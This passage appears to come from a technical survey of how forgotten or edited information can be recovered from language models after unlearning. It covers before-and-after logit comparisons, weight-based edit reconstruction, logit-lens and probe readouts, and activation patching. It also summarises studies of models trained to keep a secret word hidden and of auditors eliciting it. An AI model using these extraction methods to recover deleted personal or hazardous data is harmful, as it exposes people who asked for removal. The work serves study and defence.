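Importance sampling works only if its search finds at least some inputs that trigger the output. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest targets the search often finds none, which makes the estimate zero. The recombination method instead mainly overestimates the probability of rare events, because it treats uncorrelated parts of an activation as independent when they can still depend on each other.

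The paper instead splits a rare event into a series of more likely steps, each requiring a higher score than the last, and multiplies their conditional probabilities. A one-in-a-billion event might become nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance, which is common enough to measure. Wu and Hilton's experiments cover only single-token outputs and inputs whose tokens are independent. In normal use, a harmful answer has many tokens and responds to a meaningful question. To estimate its probability with any of these methods, a developer would also need a precise test for whether an answer is harmful.

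## Comparing output probabilities before and after unlearning

Rank audits and repeated sampling use only the model after unlearning. Someone who also has the earlier version can give both models the same text and see which tokens lost probability. Ideally, the models differ only in that the later one's probabilities no longer reflect the forgotten text, so the differences between their probabilities can indicate what unlearning removed.

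The problem is older than unlearning for language models. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, lists discrepancies between trained and unlearned models as a source of leaks. Some of the attacks it describes infer the labels of deleted examples with access only to a prediction service.

### The log-probability difference

For a token v that might follow a text x, the difference is

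$$g(v) = \log p_{\text{before}}(v \mid x) - \log p_{\text{after}}(v \mid x)$$

A positive value means that the token lost probability. When an intervention subtracts 8 from A's logit in the five-token example, A's difference is 6.25 and that of every other token is −1.75. But nobody needs the comparison to find A there, because the earlier model already gave it a probability of 0.83. The comparison helps more when the earlier model had only partly learned the answer, as in this second example:

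| Token | Probability before | Probability after | Difference | Combined probability (w = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 0.10 | 1.25 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.60 | −0.29 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.20 | −0.29 | 0.07 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.69 | 0.01 |

Both versions rank B first, so greedy decoding gives the wrong answer with either. Only A became less likely after unlearning.

The token with the largest difference isn't always the answer, though. A token whose probability drops from one in a billion to one in a trillion has a difference of 6.9, far more than A's, but both models were extremely unlikely to write it.

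### Extraction with both versions

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference as *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*, use the difference to guide text generation. They treat the earlier model as a copy of the later one that has moved part of the way towards the forgotten text:

$$p_{\text{before}} \propto p_{\text{after}}^{\,1-\lambda}\; q^{\,\lambda}$$

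Here q is the distribution of the forgotten text, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the amount of training on it. Solving for q gives, up to a constant,

$$\log q = \log p_{\text{after}} + w\,(\log p_{\text{before}} - \log p_{\text{after}}), \qquad w = \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

Setting w to 1 gives the earlier model, and setting it to 2 moves the same distance again in the same direction, which is how A reaches 0.72 in the table. At each step, the method picks the token with the highest q among those to which the earlier model gave a probability at least 1/100,000 that of its top choice. This filter removes tokens like the one-in-a-billion example.

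Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B on each data set, then fine-tuned the same base models again with 10% of the data, the forget set, left out. They gave the extraction method the first half of each forgotten passage, or the question for TOFU, and compared its output with greedy decoding from each version alone. The table shows how often the output contained every word of the true continuation in the right order.

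| Data set and model | Later version alone | Earlier version alone | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE news, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| MUSE news, Llama-2-7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU, Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU, Llama-2-7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| WMDP, Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| WMDP, Llama-2-7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

The WMDP text was general biology from the benchmark's retain set, which covers knowledge the model should keep after unlearning, so these rates don't measure the recovery of hazardous knowledge.

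For Llama-2-7B on MUSE, the earlier model alone produces seven-eighths of the recoverable passages, and comparing the two models adds only 5.4 percentage points to the recovery rate. For Phi-1.5, the comparison more than doubles the rate. Its advantage shrank as the researchers trained the earlier model for more epochs, because a model that has thoroughly memorised a passage will produce it without the comparison. The method is most useful for text that the earlier model had learned but didn't quite rank first.

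The best value of w also depends on how thoroughly the earlier model memorised the data. Wu and colleagues used 2 for Phi-1.5 and 1.4 for Llama-2-7B, which worked well in tests on MUSE. In those tests they could check the output against the forgotten text, but an outsider without that text would have to guess w.

Another experiment simulated a medical model, using 1,000 patient records written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacker knew details such as a patient's name, date of birth and date of visit. Of the 100 records in the forget set, the method recovered 21 in full, compared with 14 using only the model before unlearning and none using only the model after unlearning.

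### Why exact retraining does not prevent this

The later models in this experiment were retrained, and they revealed almost nothing by themselves. The method works even if they contain no trace of the forgotten text, because it uses them only to show what a model would predict without training on that text. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2024) also argues that access to both the original and unlearned models creates a new risk even when the unlearning is perfect.

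The comparison extracted less after cruder unlearning than after exact retraining. On TOFU with Phi-1.5, it raised the extraction rate from 7.0% to 12.0% after retraining, but only to 7.3% after gradient ascent and 8.0% after NPO. Gradient ascent with a retain term, which did the least damage to the model's other knowledge, came closest to retraining at 9.0%. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to this damage, which changes the model in many ways unrelated to the forget set and so makes the difference between the two models a noisier guide to that set. Part of the gap may also come from their setting w to 1.2 for these methods and 2 for retraining.

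Two defences were tested on MUSE. The first added unrelated text during retraining, so that the difference between the two models would no longer reflect only the forget set. Even with ten times as much unrelated text as forgotten text, the extraction rate fell only slightly. The second added random noise to each training update. Enough noise brought extraction down to about the level of the earlier model alone, but the retrained model then did barely better than a model that had never been fine-tuned on the data it was supposed to keep. Neither defence reduces what the earlier model reveals by itself.

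### Reconstruction without a known opening

The extraction method needs the start of each forgotten passage. *TRACE* (2026) does not, but it needs the model's weights from before and after unlearning. It first compares the two versions' input embeddings, the numbers that a model looks up for each token. Unlearning changes the embeddings of tokens in the texts it trains on, so the comparison gives a short list of candidate tokens.

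TRACE then builds sentences from these candidates one token at a time, keeping those with the highest score:

$$\text{CFS}(x) = \frac{\text{PPL}_{\text{after}}(x) - \text{PPL}_{\text{before}}(x)}{\text{PPL}_{\text{before}}(x)^{A}}$$

PPL is perplexity, the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token, so it is high when a model assigns low probability to the text's tokens. The score favours text that is likely under the earlier model and unlikely under the later one. The exponent A grows with the length of the text, so an awkward opening can survive but awkward sentences are penalised. A broad search first collects openings that may belong to different passages, then a narrower search completes them.

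On TOFU, TRACE fully recovered 90% to 96% of the forgotten samples from Llama-2-7B across six unlearning methods. A search guided by perplexity alone recovered 7.5% to 29%. On two smaller models, TinyLlama-1.1B and Qwen2.5-3B, TRACE recovered 65% to 79%. Most of the published rates are multiples of 1.25%, which suggests about 80 samples per setting.

These rates are much higher than those Wu and colleagues reported, but the experiments differ too much to compare directly. TRACE was designed for unlearning that updates an existing model. Retraining from the base model would presumably change the embeddings of nearly every token in the data, so the first step would narrow the search much less.

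### Recovering model edits

Model editing makes smaller changes than unlearning, and someone with the weights can exploit the structure of those changes. The most common methods find the layer that stores a fact and add a matrix to that layer's weights. In *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) prove that this matrix contains a fingerprint of the subjects of the edited facts.

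A batch of N edits adds a matrix of rank N to the model's weights, so the rank gives the number of edits. After a correction that an attacker can estimate from public text, the matrix's rows lie in the space spanned by the model's hidden states for the edited subjects. Sun and colleagues subtract the old weights from the new ones to get the matrix, recover this space, and check which of 2,000 candidate names have hidden states closest to it.

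They compare this with a baseline that uses only the output logits. The baseline gives both versions of the model the same generic sentence about each candidate and measures how much their next-token distributions differ, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. It predicts that the names with the largest divergence are the edited subjects. The table shows the share of edited subjects that each approach found on CounterFact, a set of factual statements, after edits with a method called MEMIT.

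| Model | 10 edits, weights | 10 edits, logits only | 100 edits, weights | 100 edits, logits only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 98% | 96% | 95% | 88% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 100% | 96% | 99% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 100% | 88% | 94% | 59% |

With one edit at a time, logits were enough to find the subject in every test but one. Larger batches of edits also disturb predictions about other names, and the logit-only results get worse. For Llama, the share of subjects found fell to 45% after 100 edits with another method, AlphaEdit. That is still well above the 5% expected from picking 100 names at random from 2,000, so the logits reveal a lot about which subjects were edited.

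Sun and colleagues next try to identify which fact about the subject changed, using only output probabilities for this step even in their main attack. Editing makes a model very confident of its new answer, so the entropy of its prediction drops sharply for the edited statement. They test 1,000 sentence templates for each subject and pick the one with the largest relative drop in entropy from the earlier model to the later one. After 100 MEMIT edits, their first choice was right for 47% to 51% of the CounterFact edits. Choosing the template with the lowest entropy in the later model alone was right for 31% to 37%, so having the earlier model helps moderately.

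Once an attacker has the subject and the template, they can get the original answer from the earlier model. The whole procedure, starting from the weights, recovered 32% to 35% of the original CounterFact answers on the first guess and 74% to 81% within 20 guesses. On zsRE, a question-answering dataset, it recovered only 7% to 28% on the first guess.

The candidate lists always contained the right subject and template, which makes the task easier. But expanding the list of names to 10 million lowered the weight-based attack's success by at most three percentage points. The entropy step also relies on the edit making the model confident in a replacement, so unlearning that leaves the model uncertain would not produce the same drop in entropy.

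As a defence, Sun and colleagues propose subspace camouflage, which mixes the hidden states of unrelated decoy subjects into the update while preserving its effect on the real ones. At moderate strength, the edits worked as well as before, and the share of subjects that the logit-only baseline found in Llama fell from 66% to 3%. The real subjects still had an average rank of 324 among the 2,000 candidates, compared with about 1,000 in a random order, so an attacker willing to check a longer list would still have an advantage. The model's share of correct answers about the decoys also fell, from 51% to 36%.

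### Detecting that a model has undergone unlearning

Someone using an unfamiliar model may not know whether its developer has made it unlearn anything. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell original models from unlearned ones by their responses. The classifiers were over 90% accurate even on prompts unrelated to the forgotten material.

The study covers four models, each unlearned with RMU and with NPO on WMDP. One kind of classifier uses only the text of a response. The other uses pre-logit activations, the term in Chen, Pal and colleagues' conference poster for the hidden vector from which the output layer computes the logits. An API doesn't normally return this vector. The logits are a linear function of it, so access to the full logits should support similar detection, but a short top-k list contains much less information.

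NPO was easy to detect from text alone. Papernotes' summary of the study, *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, reports accuracy of 99% to 100% for Zephyr-7B on every kind of prompt, because NPO damages a model's writing in general. RMU was harder to detect. On general knowledge questions from MMLU, where guessing would score 50%, text-only accuracy was 54% for Zephyr-7B, 77% for Qwen2.5-14B, 79% for Llama-3.1-8B and 96% for Yi-34B, according to the benchmark site Wizwand's *RMU Unlearning Detection on MMLU (test)*. Accuracy using the activations was generally above 90%.

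Chen, Pal and colleagues conclude that unlearning is easier to detect in larger models. In the text results, it was easiest to detect in the largest of the four models and hardest in the smallest. But the models come from different families, and unlearning was slightly harder to detect in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen than in the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

The classifier's high accuracy on unrelated prompts also depends on its training data, half of which were responses to WMDP questions and half responses to MMLU questions. When the researchers used only WMDP questions, text-only accuracy for Llama on MMLU fell from 79% to 52%, according to Papernotes. The classifier needs labelled responses from some model both before and after unlearning, although a classifier trained on one model often works on another. It might also respond to any extra fine-tuning, which researchers could test with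 a control model fine-tuned for a different purpose.

A positive result shows that a developer has probably used unlearning, but not what the model forgot. For example, an answer about clustering algorithms can be enough to identify an RMU model without indicating that the forgotten subject was biology. To find out what was forgotten, an investigator has to supply candidate texts and test each one. Chen, Pal and colleagues did this with statistics such as entropy and identified forgotten items with over 70% accuracy, according to Papernotes. *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (Deepak, Mou and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy of up to 99% in a study of 258 models.

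These tests can confirm a guess about the forgotten text, but they don't produce the text. Confirming a guess can still be a serious leak if the guess is a named person's record, because it reveals that the record was in the training data and that someone wanted it removed.

### Who has both versions

The comparison is easiest with open-weight models, because a developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded. Some pairs are deliberately public, such as Zephyr-7B and its RMU version, which *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* compares. Business partners who run a developer's model on their own machines may also have the weights from before and after a deletion request.

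To compare the two versions of a model behind an API, an outsider needs scores from both. A provider that offers dated snapshots side by side could allow this until it retires the older one. After that, the outsider has only the older version's scores that they saved. Wu and colleagues consider an attacker who had already tried to extract particular passages and kept the logits.

However, saved logits are much less useful than a working model. Each set applies only to the exact text that came before it, so once the comparison picks a different token from the one the attacker originally generated, the remaining saved logits no longer apply, and the attacker can't query the retired model for new ones. Saved logits might be enough to correct a single-token fact, but probably not to reconstruct a paragraph.

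Sources disagree about how long developers keep old versions. *TRACE* says developers commonly keep them for rollback, auditing and debugging, which would make them available to employees or to someone who breaks in. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues that compliance usually requires a provider to take the original model offline as soon as the unlearned one replaces it, so it assumes the attacker has access only to the unlearned one. Neither gives figures on what providers do.

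Successive commercial models usually differ in more ways than a single deletion. The test with added unrelated data suggests that other changes don't easily hide the forgotten text, but both models in that test started from the same base weights and had similar training. A successor with a new architecture or training run would be a much poorer reference.

### The difference as evidence of deletion

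A provider can also use the comparison to show that it has acted on a deletion request. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and A.P., 2026) averages the log-probability difference over the tokens of each answer. It counts an unlearning method as auditable if a randomly chosen forgotten answer has a larger average difference than a randomly chosen retained one at least 95% of the time. Three of eleven methods mostly failed this test on TOFU, including plain gradient ascent, which changes the model's scores for everything.

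Their remedy, GapWiden, trains the later model until the average difference on forgotten answers reaches 6, which makes each token about 400 times less likely on average. A second term keeps the difference on retained answers near zero. The larger difference on forgotten answers gives the provider clear evidence that they were suppressed, though not that they were removed. It also makes these answers easier to spot for anyone else who has both versions, and Tiwary and colleagues found that GapWiden made them easier to recognise from the later model's behaviour alone.

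They therefore add GapVeil, which controls what users see. The original model drafts a reply, and the system compares the two models' log-probabilities for that draft. If they differ too much, the system discards the draft and has the original model write another with the rejected content words blocked. Users get fluent replies without the telltale low scores, and on average the combined method improved forgetting, retention and resistance to detection. But GapVeil works only if the provider keeps running the original model, which learned the deleted data and still writes every reply.

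## Reading suppressed answers from intermediate layers with the logit lens

Comparing a model before and after unlearning requires both versions. Someone who has only the later version's weights can instead compare the model's output with its earlier layers. A language model passes its hidden states through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B). Each layer revises them, and only the final revision becomes logits. If an answer can be read from a middle layer but is missing from the output, the later layers have suppressed it.

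### How the lens works

The logit lens applies the model's output layer to a hidden state before the remaining layers have run:

$$z^{(\ell)} = W_U\,\phi(h_\ell)$$

Here h_ℓ is the hidden state after layer ℓ, φ is the normalisation the model applies just before its output layer, and W_U is the output matrix, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. At the last layer, the formula gives the model's real logits. At an earlier layer, it gives the logits the model would produce if the computation stopped there. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) credits the technique to nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer who introduced it in a 2020 blog post.

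An answer normally rises in rank from layer to layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a twelve-layer model continuing the sequence A B C A B. Under the lens, C may first appear among the 20 most likely tokens at layer 6, and it then rises to first place by the final layer.

A suppressed answer can instead rise and then fall. Suppose the model in the five-token example has four layers, and the intervention changed only the last one. The lens might then give these logits:

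| After layer | A | B | C | D | E | Probability of A | Rank of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 0.03 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 4 (output) | −3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.0016 | 5 |

An unrelated token ranks first after the first layer, as often happens in early layers. A ranks first after the second and third layers, then drops to last when the fourth layer subtracts 8 from its logit. Greedy decoding from the output gives B, but A can still be read by applying the logit lens at layer 3.

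Training doesn't prepare intermediate hidden states for the output matrix, so the lens can misread them, especially in early layers. For this reason *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, used the lens only on the last ten layers. The tuned lens, which dates from 2023, corrects the mismatch by learning a translation for each layer:

$$z^{(\ell)}_{\text{tuned}} = W_U\,\phi(M_\ell h_\ell + c_\ell)$$

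*LLM Microscope* (2025) explains that training adjusts the matrix M_ℓ and the vector c_ℓ to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's distribution and the model's final output on general text. This gives better-calibrated predictions for intermediate layers, according to *What do your logits know?* (2026). But because the tuned lens is trained to predict the final output, its translation could also learn to suppress an answer that the later layers suppress in the training text.

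Neither lens shows how the model uses the information. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite the top token at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear among the top tokens.

### Facts edited out of GPT-J

In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) used the lens to test whether model editing deletes facts. They chose 587 facts from CounterFact and 454 from zsRE that GPT-J, an open-weight model, knew and could state in a single token. They tried to delete each fact separately, using either ROME, which changes a weight matrix in one layer, or MEMIT, which spreads its changes over three. In the basic version, the edit trains the model to answer the question with the word "dummy".

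Patil and colleagues count a fact as recovered if it appears anywhere in a short list of guesses, whose maximum length B is the candidate budget:

$$\text{Success@}B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[y_i \in C_i\right], \qquad |C_i| \le B$$

Here y_i is the deleted answer to question i and C_i is the list of guesses. They give three reasons for allowing several guesses. A thief may be able to try several passwords, and a harasser can write to several possible addresses. Someone who has asked a company to delete their phone number would also object if a method reliably produced the number in a list of ten.

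They built the lists in two ways. The head projection readout takes the k most likely tokens from each of several layers, so a budget of 20 allows four tokens from each of five layers. The probability delta readout takes the tokens whose probability rises or falls most between one layer and the next. In the four-layer example, A's probability falls by 0.825 at the last layer, more than any other token's at any step, so this readout could find A with a single guess.

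With 20 guesses per fact, the logit lens recovered up to 38% of the CounterFact facts that ROME had deleted from the model. With a single guess, it recovered 18%, and allowing more than 20 added little. A third method, which needed no access to the inner layers, sampled answers to reworded versions of the question and recovered up to 29%.

Patil and colleagues then changed the edit's training objective. Two of their defences act on the inner layers as well as the output. One keeps the answer out of the top tokens in the lens distributions, and the other, the max-entropy defence, makes those distributions as flat as possible. The table shows the share of CounterFact answers recovered within 20 candidates.

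| Editing method and objective | Head projection | Probability delta | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, output "dummy" | 37% | 38% | 29% |
| ROME, lower the answer's probability | 22% | 25% | 23% |
| ROME, keep the answer out of the top tokens | 4% | 20% | 28% |
| ROME, max-entropy | 2% | 2% | 28% |
| MEMIT, output "dummy" | 67% | 73% | 49% |
| MEMIT, max-entropy | 34% | 39% | 51% |

With ROME, the max-entropy defence cut the share of answers recovered by the best lens readout from 38% to 2.4%. The other defence, designed to block head projection, worked well against that readout, but the probability delta readout still recovered a fifth of the answers. Neither defence helped much against reworded questions, and max-entropy was far less effective with MEMIT. Max-entropy also lowered accuracy on related facts by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 3.8 for the basic edit.

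These recovery rates would be easier to interpret with a baseline. If a question asks which country a town is in, a model that never learned the answer could still include the right country in a list of 20. Guessing is a less likely explanation for the 18% recovered with one candidate.

### Models trained to hide a word

Researchers can also use the lens to look for knowledge that a model uses but doesn't state. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game. Each copy gives hints about its own secret word without saying it. The word appears in neither the training conversations nor the prompt, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to give.

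When the model with the secret word "smile" gave hints without ever writing the word, the word's lens probability peaked between layers 30 and 37. The researchers therefore used layer 32 to test all the models. They averaged each token's lens probability over the whole reply, excluded the tokens that the model had written, and returned the highest-scoring tokens that remained.

Each model gave ten replies. With one guess per reply, the lens found the secret word at least once for 35% of the models, and with five guesses for 75%. The success rates for individual replies were 16.5% with one guess and 35% with five. The 75% figure allows up to 50 different candidate words per model, compared with 20 in the GPT-J study. A separate language model that read only the hints did better than the lens, guessing the word at least once for 95% of the models.

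In a later paper, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues report that such narrow training had biased the models' activations towards their secrets, which made the lens unrealistically effective. They trained new models on a mixture with ten times as much unrelated conversation as secret-related data. The secrets included words, the user's gender and an encoded instruction. A smaller language model, acting as the auditor, tried to guess each secret from a reply, with or without the lens's top tokens.

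On ordinary requests, the lens tokens raised the auditor's success rate in most settings. As a control, the researchers took the same readout from the original model, which had not learned the secret. Those tokens gave no benefit or misled the auditor, except with the encoded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode. The improvement therefore came from what the models had learned in training, not from the auditor having more text.

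The lens worked less well when the auditor asked for the secret directly. A model can refuse such a question without retrieving the secret, leaving little in the hidden states for the lens to find. Supplying the start of a reply, which requires no access to the inner layers, exposed the secret more than 90% of the time for the gender and encoded-instruction models.

### A direction that the output can't show

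Information can also reach the last hidden state without affecting the output. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, prove a theorem about this case. The output layer computes the logits from the last hidden state R as WR + b, where W is the output matrix and b is a constant vector. Suppose that some direction v in the space of hidden states satisfies

$$Wv = \lambda\,(1, 1, \ldots, 1)$$

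Moving the hidden state a distance a along v then adds aλ to every logit, which leaves every probability unchanged.

In the five-token example, the logits after suppression are −3, 3, 2, 1 and 0. With λ = 2, moving the hidden state one unit along v adds 2 to every logit, giving −1, 5, 4, 3 and 2, and leaves the probabilities unchanged. A model could therefore move its hidden state one way along v for a person with blood type A and the other way for a person with type B without changing the output probabilities. Someone with access to the hidden state could tell the two apart by measuring its position along v. The shift would also be visible in the raw logits unless λ is zero, but not in the log-probabilities.

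The theorem also covers directions that shift the logits almost equally, with each entry of Wv within ε of λ. Let S be the sensitive content and μ the average position along v for each value of S. Other influences add noise to that position with variance τ². The theorem gives two bounds:

$$I(S;R) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu)}{\tau^2}\right), \qquad I(S;Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu)$$

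I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Z is the output token, C is the text before it, and N(μ) is the entropy power of μ, a measure of how spread out μ is. If ε is 0.01 and μ has a variance of 1, the output contains at most 0.00014 bits about S. If N(μ) is 15 times the noise variance, the hidden state contains at least 2 bits about S.

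The bounds are limited evidence about real facts. Entropy power is zero for any variable with a fixed list of values, such as blood type, so the lower bound is zero for these variables, although the geometric argument still holds. The bounds also aren't directly comparable, because only the output bound holds the preceding text fixed, so some of the information in the hidden state may come from the question. The argument shows that a model can keep information its output doesn't reveal, but not that any unlearning method produces such a model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' construction, in which weights of zero cut hidden features off from the output, is an extreme case of the same idea.

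The logit lens uses the same output matrix, so it can't show information along such a direction either. Finding it requires a different readout.

### Decoders trained on hidden states

Reisizadeh and colleagues train a new output layer, or probe, for each layer of an unlearned model. Each probe starts as a copy of the model's own output layer and learns to produce forget-set answers from the hidden states of its assigned layer. The model doesn't change. The researchers train the probes on 80% of the question-answer pairs and test them on the other 20%.

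On TOFU, for almost every unlearning method, the probes recovered more from the hidden states than the output revealed. On MUSE-News, models unlearned with several of the methods had almost stopped reproducing articles word for word, but the probes still recovered much of the text. When asked what year the presenter Paul O'Grady had hosted a party for Elton John and David Furnish, the model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, while the probe at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005.

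A probe can learn answers from its training data as well as read them from the model's layers. For Llama-2-7B, the model used on MUSE, each probe has about 131 million adjustable weights and trains on about 80 question-answer pairs. Testing on held-out questions rules out direct memorisation of the test answers, but related questions can share content. TOFU's forget set has 400 questions about 20 authors, so a random split puts nearly every author in both the training and test sets. A probe could learn an author's name from a training answer and repeat it in a test answer.

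Training the same probe on a retrained model would measure this effect, but Reisizadeh and colleagues compare their probe results only with those from the original model. Their results are therefore good evidence that output scores can differ from what a trained probe can extract, but weaker evidence of how much knowledge survived.

Their remedy is Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS), which trains the model against its own probes:

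$$\min_\theta \left[\mathcal{L}_f(\theta) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_r(\theta) - \frac{\beta}{|L_p|}\,\mathcal{L}_p(\theta, \phi^*(\theta))\right]$$

The first term is the NPO loss on the forget set, and the second is the ordinary training loss on the data to keep. In the third term, φ* is the best set of probes for the current model, and L_p in the fraction is the set of probed layers. The final loss measures how badly the probes reproduce the forgotten text, and the minus sign means that training pushes the model to increase it. In the experiments, PARS probed four layers and added about two hours of training.

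| Test | NPO | SAM | PARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, answers that imply the truth | 18.6 | – | 13.0 |
| TOFU, the same after brief retraining on forgotten data | 20.4 | – | 20.4 |
| MUSE-News, verbatim recall | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| MUSE-News, verbatim recall after brief retraining | 41.5 | 41.3 | 26.8 |
| MUSE-News, knowledge after brief retraining | 50.1 | 50.1 | 45.3 |

SAM is a version of NPO designed to withstand such retraining. PARS was clearly better than both at preventing verbatim text from returning, but on TOFU it lost its advantage over NPO. The paper's introduction claims "perfect" forgetting on TOFU and an 82.7% reduction in leak@64, the expected highest leak score among 64 sampled replies. But in its results table, answers still implied the truth 13.0% of the time, and leak@64 fell only from 84.3 to 73.7.

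### When the lens finds little

The logit lens recovers almost nothing after unlearning with RMU, which pushes hidden states towards a random vector. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) used WMDP's biology questions to compare RMU with NPO and DPO-based refusal training. They took the highest-scoring of the four option letters at each layer of Zephyr-7B and reported the accuracy of the best layer. They also trained each model further on ten examples from the retain set, which excludes the hazardous material.

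| Model | Ordinary output | Best lens layer | After training on ten retain-set examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4% | 66.2% | – |
| RMU | 29.9% | 31.8% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 38.6% | 52.7% |
| DPO refusal training | 27.9% | 48.2% | 57.0% |

All three treated models have near-chance accuracy in their ordinary output, but the logit lens recovers about half of what refusal training hid, a quarter of what NPO hid and almost nothing from RMU. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results makes the lens look slightly better than it is.

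RMU left the knowledge in the weights but kept it from reaching a form that the lens could read, so the knowledge seems to have been removed when judged by the lens alone. Training on ten examples without the hazardous material restored nearly all of the model's original accuracy, and those examples can't have taught it the answers. Łucki and colleagues also restored accuracy to 64.7% without changing the weights, by removing certain directions from the activations.

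*Beyond forgetting* (Huu-Tien, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes RMU as filling the model's hidden states with noise that obscures the target knowledge. The lens multiplies that noise by the output matrix and produces meaningless logits. A trained probe can work around the noise more easily, which may be why Reisizadeh and colleagues recovered more from RMU with free-text probes than its low multiple-choice accuracy suggested. However, the readout in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* found nothing after RMU or NPO. A negative result from any one readout is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge was removed.

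### Testing whether another model can use the information

Even when a lens or probe can read an answer, the model may be unable to use it. Activation patching tests this by copying hidden states from one model into another while it runs and measuring the effect on the output. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) uses this method to calculate an Unlearning Depth Score, with a retrained model as the control.

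They run the original model on a question and its correct answer. At one layer, they replace the hidden states that predict the answer with those of the retrained model, then record how far the answer's average logprob falls. Call this drop d_ret. They repeat the test with hidden states from the unlearned model to get d_unl. If unlearning has worked, the two drops should be about equal. The score combines the layers where d_ret exceeds 0.05:

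$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_\ell d_{\text{ret},\ell}\cdot \text{clip}\left(d_{\text{unl},\ell}/d_{\text{ret},\ell},\,0,\,1\right)}{\sum_\ell d_{\text{ret},\ell}}$$

Clipping keeps each ratio between 0 and 1. If the logprob falls by 2.0 with the retrained model's states and by 0.5 with the unlearned model's, that layer scores 0.25, so most of the fact is still usable there. As a check, the researchers scored models trained without 10%, 50% and 100% of TOFU's forget set. For the smallest Llama model, the scores were 0.15, 0.50 and 1.00.

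Lee, Kim and Jo then compared 20 measures of unlearning. In one test, they scored how well each measure separated 30 models trained on the forget set from 30 trained without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The depth score reached 0.971, and a logit-lens measure that also used the retrained model as a reference reached 0.927. When they also counted stability under 4-bit rounding and brief retraining, the depth score ranked first and the logit-lens measure second. The lens appears useful when it has a proper control, although shifts in the hidden states can still distort its results.

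Patching in the opposite direction shows where an answer forms. *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) copied hidden states from a model trained on all of TOFU's invented authors into one trained without the ones to be forgotten. Alone, the second model predicted 61% of the answer tokens correctly, mostly because many are ordinary words. With one hidden state copied in at each prediction, it predicted all of them correctly. The copied states must therefore have contained the missing facts in a form the second model could use.

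The earliest layer at which copying the hidden state worked varied widely from one token to another. This is more informative than success at the last layer, which is almost guaranteed because only the output layer remains. The copied states came from a model that had not undergone unlearning, so the experiment shows where unlearning needs to act but not what it leaves behind.

### Unlearning at chosen layers

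If an answer forms at a particular layer, editing only later layers may not remove it. Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026), in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on chemistry, history and law questions in several languages. They then used RMU, an unlearning method, on one layer at a time to make the model forget the chemistry. They did the unlearning in English, Spanish and Portuguese and tested the model in four more languages.

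| Edited layer | English chemistry | German chemistry | German history and law |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 68% | 58% |
| 2 | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| 9 | 2% | 1% | 49% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 56% |
| 30 | 86% | 69% | 58% |

Editing layer 2 destroyed much of the model's ability in languages not used for unlearning, and editing layer 30 had no effect. Layers 9 and 16 gave the best results. In intermediate layers, the average probability of the correct English answer under the logit lens fell from about 29% to 1.5% after the middle-layer edits and stayed at 29% after the edit to layer 30.

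Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu take the drop as confirmation of "genuine" removal. But they used RMU, and the WMDP results show that knowledge can return after ten unrelated examples even when the lens score after RMU is low. The model answered as well after the edit to layer 30 as before it, so that edit isn't a case of hidden suppression. Editing layer 16 brought the English score to 0%, below the 12% the model scored before it was taught the answers, which suggests over-unlearning.

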